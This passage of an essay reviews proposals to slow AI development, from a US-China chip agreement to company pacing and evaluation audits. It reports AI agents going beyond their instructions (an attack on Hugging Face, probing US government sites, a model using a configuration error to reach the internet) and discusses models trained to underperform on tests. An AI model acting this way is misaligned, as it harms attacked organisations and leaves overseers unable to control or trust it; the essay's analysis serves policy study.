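| China's leaders | Accept the proposal |
| Both governments | Make chip designers and factories sell AI chips only to licensed customers |
| Both governments | Trace existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect |
| Both governments | Raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts |

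The authors estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. They also want AI companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their systems, and they want power spread across several companies and countries. In 2023, Larsen favoured a single project and less publication. The circumstances differ, since openness is less likely to feed a race if both governments are enforcing a limit. But the change supports his earlier point that the right request depends on a situation outsiders cannot foresee.

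Some people would still prefer secrecy. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that most progress in AI had come from researchers freely sharing their ideas, and that a serious plan would restrict such sharing. One of the authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

The main criticism, which Friedman makes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. Friedman notes that individual authors gave the plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that by their own analysis the agreement would have about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

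*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the objection more concrete. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how AI systems might keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. The critic doubts that either country would give its rival the power to cripple its economy without first agreeing on a procedure for settling such disputes. China might also see no need for a deal, since it leads in many other industries and is perhaps only eight months behind in AI.

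One of the authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and that whichever side was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. The reply covers what the agreement would achieve, but not how to get the governments to sign it. Zvi Mowshowitz partly answered this in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writing that political ideas often look hopelessly naive until circumstances change, as lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments did before the COVID-19 pandemic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Axios in *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right course to an audience that would probably not listen.

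By Wentworth's test, the plan is far more specific about actions than Larsen was in 2023, but less specific about whom to approach. It refers only to "the US president," and according to Mowshowitz the authors expect the decisive choice to come after the 2028 election, so nobody yet knows who will make it. The plan also breaks Wentworth's rule that planners should count only on their own actions and on what others will predictably do. Alexander says openly that America is wise in the story because the authors made it so. Kokotajlo told Semafor that they aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more savvy people would turn it into something compelling.

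The group's short-term proposals come closer to passing. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggested tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress. The US could take all of these steps without Beijing's consent, and the congressional staff and officials who would have to draft and enforce them are already in their jobs.

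## How to change the way an AI company decides

Larsen wanted AI companies to decide well once events became extreme. When Wasil asked for an example, Larsen made up a story in which OpenAI and DeepMind are racing to build AGI. A junior OpenAI employee who runs evaluations during training sees on a graph that a model is quickly becoming far more intelligent than any person, much as the program AlphaZero became vastly superhuman at chess in less than a day. The employee stops the training run and shows the graph to the company's leaders. They warn DeepMind at once, and both companies stop scaling up their models. Cooperating gives them a lead over the next developer, which Larsen guessed would be about six months. They use that time to solve alignment with the help of AI systems of roughly human ability, and then release an aligned superintelligence.

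This works only if the evaluation reveals the danger while there is still time to stop the run, and a junior employee is able to stop it. OpenAI's leaders must believe the result, and so must a rival that didn't run the test. Six months must be enough to finish the research, and competitors must not catch up in that time.

That last assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Two companies can wait only until a third catches up, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes three frontier companies in its worked example. If Anthropic carried on, a pause by OpenAI and DeepMind would gain almost nothing. If all three stopped, the next rivals would probably be Chinese. The critic of Plan A put China perhaps eight months behind, which is close to Larsen's figure. The lead might last longer than that gap suggests if, as Kokotajlo expects, an American slowdown also slowed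 China.

The six months in Larsen's story may also be too short. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limits that they think would add a year before the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. They say even a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI twice stopped training models in 2026, the closest real case to the story. The first halt followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI start-up Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the halt in August, although Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates it to July.

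OpenAI announced the second halt in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes the halt to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which would mean the halt began several days before OpenAI announced it.

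The halts are some evidence of operational adequacy. Larsen wanted everyone at a company to be alert because so many things can go wrong. OpenAI did act, and it said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. But it acted after its systems had misbehaved, whereas the employee in Larsen's story catches the danger during training. An outside evaluator, Transluce, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote.

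The story also depends on the rival stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, but he did not ask them to halt training. An 11-day pause at one company probably delayed AGI by much less than 11 days, since its rivals could continue and its own researchers could do other work.

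*Coordinated Pausing* turns something like Larsen's story into a standing procedure. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. The other developers are told of the result and pause related work too. They all resume only after analysing the danger and meeting safety thresholds. In the simplest of its four versions, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure. A shared pause makes it easier for a company to admit to a dangerous result, because it doesn't fall behind by doing so, though it still loses the money it would have made by releasing the model.

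### Why large organisations decide badly

Wentworth doubted that a company could become as competent as Larsen's story requires. He thought organisations of more than about 100 people were almost never sane, and that those with more than about ten normally had a good deal of insanity, however able their employees were.

In his account, the trouble begins when a firm grows too large for people to understand each other's work well enough to recognise what is valuable. Promotions and raises then go to work whose value is easy to see. Google's engineers, he said, build shiny new features that count towards promotion and neglect bad bugs if colleagues would struggle to judge the value of fixing them. Middle managers can then shape the rewards by controlling what others see. Those who hide bad news and display good news tend to rise, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. Eventually the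 people who did well under these rules defend them, newcomers copy their colleagues, and the habits become part of the firm's culture.

Wasil asked for examples of institutions that had become more competent. Wentworth gave none, and said that institutions usually don't. More often, he said, a new institution replaces the old one, or a competent group inside the old one grows until it eclipses the rest. He thought reform was possible in principle, but that people don't understand well how to do it.

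Wentworth allowed for some exceptions. Trading firms get feedback so quickly that visible success closely tracks real value. A company made up of small, mostly independent teams would also be easier to improve, and talking to its junior staff would make more sense. OpenAI, with perhaps a hundred employees at the time, was near the edge of the size range in which he saw some hope. It has since grown to several thousand.

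Wentworth supported this model with examples rather than data, and aviation is a difficult case for it. The US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, as the AI Futures Project notes, and very large companies build aircraft to that standard. Aircraft makers can learn from crashes, which AI companies could not do after an extinction. They also answer to a regulator, which seems to matter given Wentworth's claim that the incentives that distort companies come mostly from outside and differ little from one company to another. A law that changed those incentives would affect every company at once, while persuading one company's staff would leave the incentives in place.

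Larsen replied that a company might not need a new culture. Employees could keep chasing visible achievements, provided they all knew that leaking a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training too large a model would kill everyone. Nobody wants to die, so each would have a reason to make the safe choice. He said he held this view weakly.

For this to work, the danger has to be common knowledge, meaning that employees believe in it, know that their colleagues do too, and therefore expect support if they object. It also has to be nearly certain and tied to a recognisable act. If an employee thinks a training run has a 2% chance of disaster, and that a rival will do the same run next month anyway, refusing would risk their career and hardly make anyone safer.

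In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". IFP (2026) later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, observed that the best-known staff had signed at a much higher rate than others. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

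The kind of concern Larsen hoped for is therefore no longer rare inside the companies. But the signatories said that competition strongly discouraged any company from slowing down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. This suggests that common knowledge of a possible danger is not enough while the incentives stay the same. It may still be necessary, since Wentworth himself granted that a company probably could not become generally competent without bringing most of its employees up to speed.

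### Tests that companies learn to pass

Wentworth's main example of a bad incentive was evaluations. Suppose one team in a company writes safety tests that every product must pass before release. Every other team then gains publicity, and perhaps money and promotions, by building products that pass. Even without cheating, a team that adjusts its product until it passes may have removed only the part of the danger that the tests can detect.

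He said the classic solution is to keep the organisation below ten people, so that everyone has enough context to notice what is going on. For larger companies he suggested four remedies, all of which he called leaky. He didn't go through their weaknesses one by one, but some are easy to see.

| Remedy | How it can leak |
|---|---|
| Design tests that are hard to game | The designers cannot anticipate every trick |
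| Keep the tests secret | Teams can infer the contents from which products fail |
| Reward teams for holding back products that fail | A successful release usually pays more |
| Reward people for finding new failures | People may report many trivial failures and miss a serious one |

Larsen thought the problem would be worse if several companies used the same tests to decide when to slow down, because employees of one company would have no hope of knowing whether another had gamed the tests. He expected tests of what a model can do to hold up better than tests of whether it is safe, though both would face the same pressure. Wentworth added that if everyone knew about the problem, more people would at least look out for it.

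Such gaming doesn't require outright cheating, because a company can get a misleading score simply by trying often enough. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Developers could choose which results to make public. Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the luckiest would on average have scored too high by about twice the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score). Meta was competing for attention rather than trying to pass a safety test, so the case is not evidence about time gained.

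If regulators used test results to decide how fast companies could develop AI, companies would want low scores. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train their models to underperform on tests of AI research ability. It suggests that auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on such tasks and by checking the company's research for signs of it. Auditors would need a great deal of access to do either.

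### Publishing less and merging

A promise not to publish advances in capabilities, which Larsen wanted from OpenAI, is much easier to check. Wentworth pointed out that everyone can see when a company publicises an advance. *Ways to buy time* had already held up Anthropic as an example, because the company had committed not to publish capabilities beyond the state of the art, and the authors hoped other companies would do the same.

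Companies have since become much more secretive. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's architecture, data and training in 2020, and Google published detailed results on how performance grows with computing power and data in 2022. The recommendations call for a return to that openness. In its technical report on GPT-4, published two months after the dialogue, OpenAI left out the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

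So Larsen largely got what he had asked for, but it is hard to tell whether this delayed anything. Secrecy may have forced rivals to rediscover some methods, but it does not slow the company that keeps the secret, and Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The secrecy also does not show that companies will keep promises that hurt their business, since hiding a valuable method from competitors usually helps it.

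Larsen hoped that the leading projects would merge. He argued that a merged project would have the combined knowledge of its members, so humanity would be able to build AGI sooner, but would actually build it later because the project would have no close rival and could wait. This argument depends on the merged project staying well ahead of everyone else and choosing to use its lead for safety.

OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this kind. OpenAI commits to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead, but the charter leaves OpenAI to judge which projects qualify. OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic after dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, but the companies did not merge. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory that year, though it already owned both. OpenAI, Anthropic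 and Google are still competing, so mergers have gained no time.

### What became of the companies' promises

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a retrospective on AI safety plans, says the leading idea in 2024 was to buy "time to burn". People working on AI safety hoped companies would promise to stop scaling up if tests revealed dangerous capabilities, and would then use the pause to have their AI systems do safety research. Anthropic had pioneered such promises, called responsible scaling policies, with METR, a non-profit that grew out of Beth Barnes's evaluations project. The less attractive alternative was for one careful company to get so far ahead in the race that it had many months to spare.

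The author, who helped set out the original idea, now thinks it is unlikely to work. *Have we already lost?* says that other companies adopted weaker or vaguer policies, many of which never mention withdrawing a model from use. xAI had plausibly broken its policy already, and Anthropic had made its own substantially less strict. OpenAI's halts, which came after the author wrote in early 2026, show that a company will sometimes stop, but stopping after an embarrassing incident is different from keeping a promise to stop at a threshold set in advance.

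In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This delayed public access but did not stop the company from developing better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased system, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it was too specialised, too dangerous or likely to speed up others. Withholding it for the last reason would be an attempt to buy time, but a company can still speed itself up by using its best model internally.

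Outside reviewers could supply some of the context that Wentworth thought large organisations lose. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, though Anthropic decided what METR could see. METR found that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was accelerating. A review like this makes it harder for a company to fool itself or others, but it delays AI development only if somebody acts on a bad result.

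In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he thinks competition can also improve companies through a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on others. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. In Wentworth's terms, this makes safety work legible to the people who decide what to reward, without first changing their culture.

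Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that job candidates may praise a practice just to get hired, which would mislead other companies about its importance. His larger objection is that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a faster race for superintelligence as well as a race for better standards, and that its standards are still far too low. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Even if Amodei's account of recruitment is right, it shows only that practices spread, not that AGI will arrive later.

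### Proposals for pacing the frontier

By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were asking for limits themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did so on the same day. They call it "pacing", which Amodei distinguishes from halting. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

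Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument for end time, and it fits Larsen's story, in which the companies stop only when they are close to superintelligence. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and has begun working with them. Amodei says the next step, coordination between companies, will need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult.

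His latest proposals include a 60- to 90-day pause before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The government might also be able to block training or releases. The AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version that would let companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Under either version, researchers could keep using older models, so the rule would delay AGI by less than each wait. Its effect would grow as AI systems did more of the research.

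The same group would prefer to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating the risk from each company. In its example, the limit is about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. With three companies at that limit, the total risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that this is enormously high, but in the same example racing ahead at full speed carries a 75% risk. It also expects companies to pressure the assessors for favourable judgements, which is the same problem Wentworth sees with evaluations.

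Larsen and Dean would instead measure what goes into AI development. Each company would log the work done on its chips, classify it, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their illustration, a company that uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities cuts this share to 19% and uses most of the difference to serve paying customers. Their estimate of a year's delay assumes that the share is capped at 15% from January 2027. Auditors can count hours of chip use more easily than they can judge a model's safety, but they would still have to decide which research improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean concede that this is hard to define and has many edge cases, so companies would have a reason to relabel their work.

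No one has yet shown that any of these proposals would gain time, and the American government may not adopt them. President Trump said in September that the US would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported, and White House adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, an attempt by a company to shape rules for its own benefit. Companies could still start publishing audited figures without a law. Larsen and Dean argue that rivals could then trust a company that said it was slowing down, and that a later law would be quicker to write because companies would already have tested the method.
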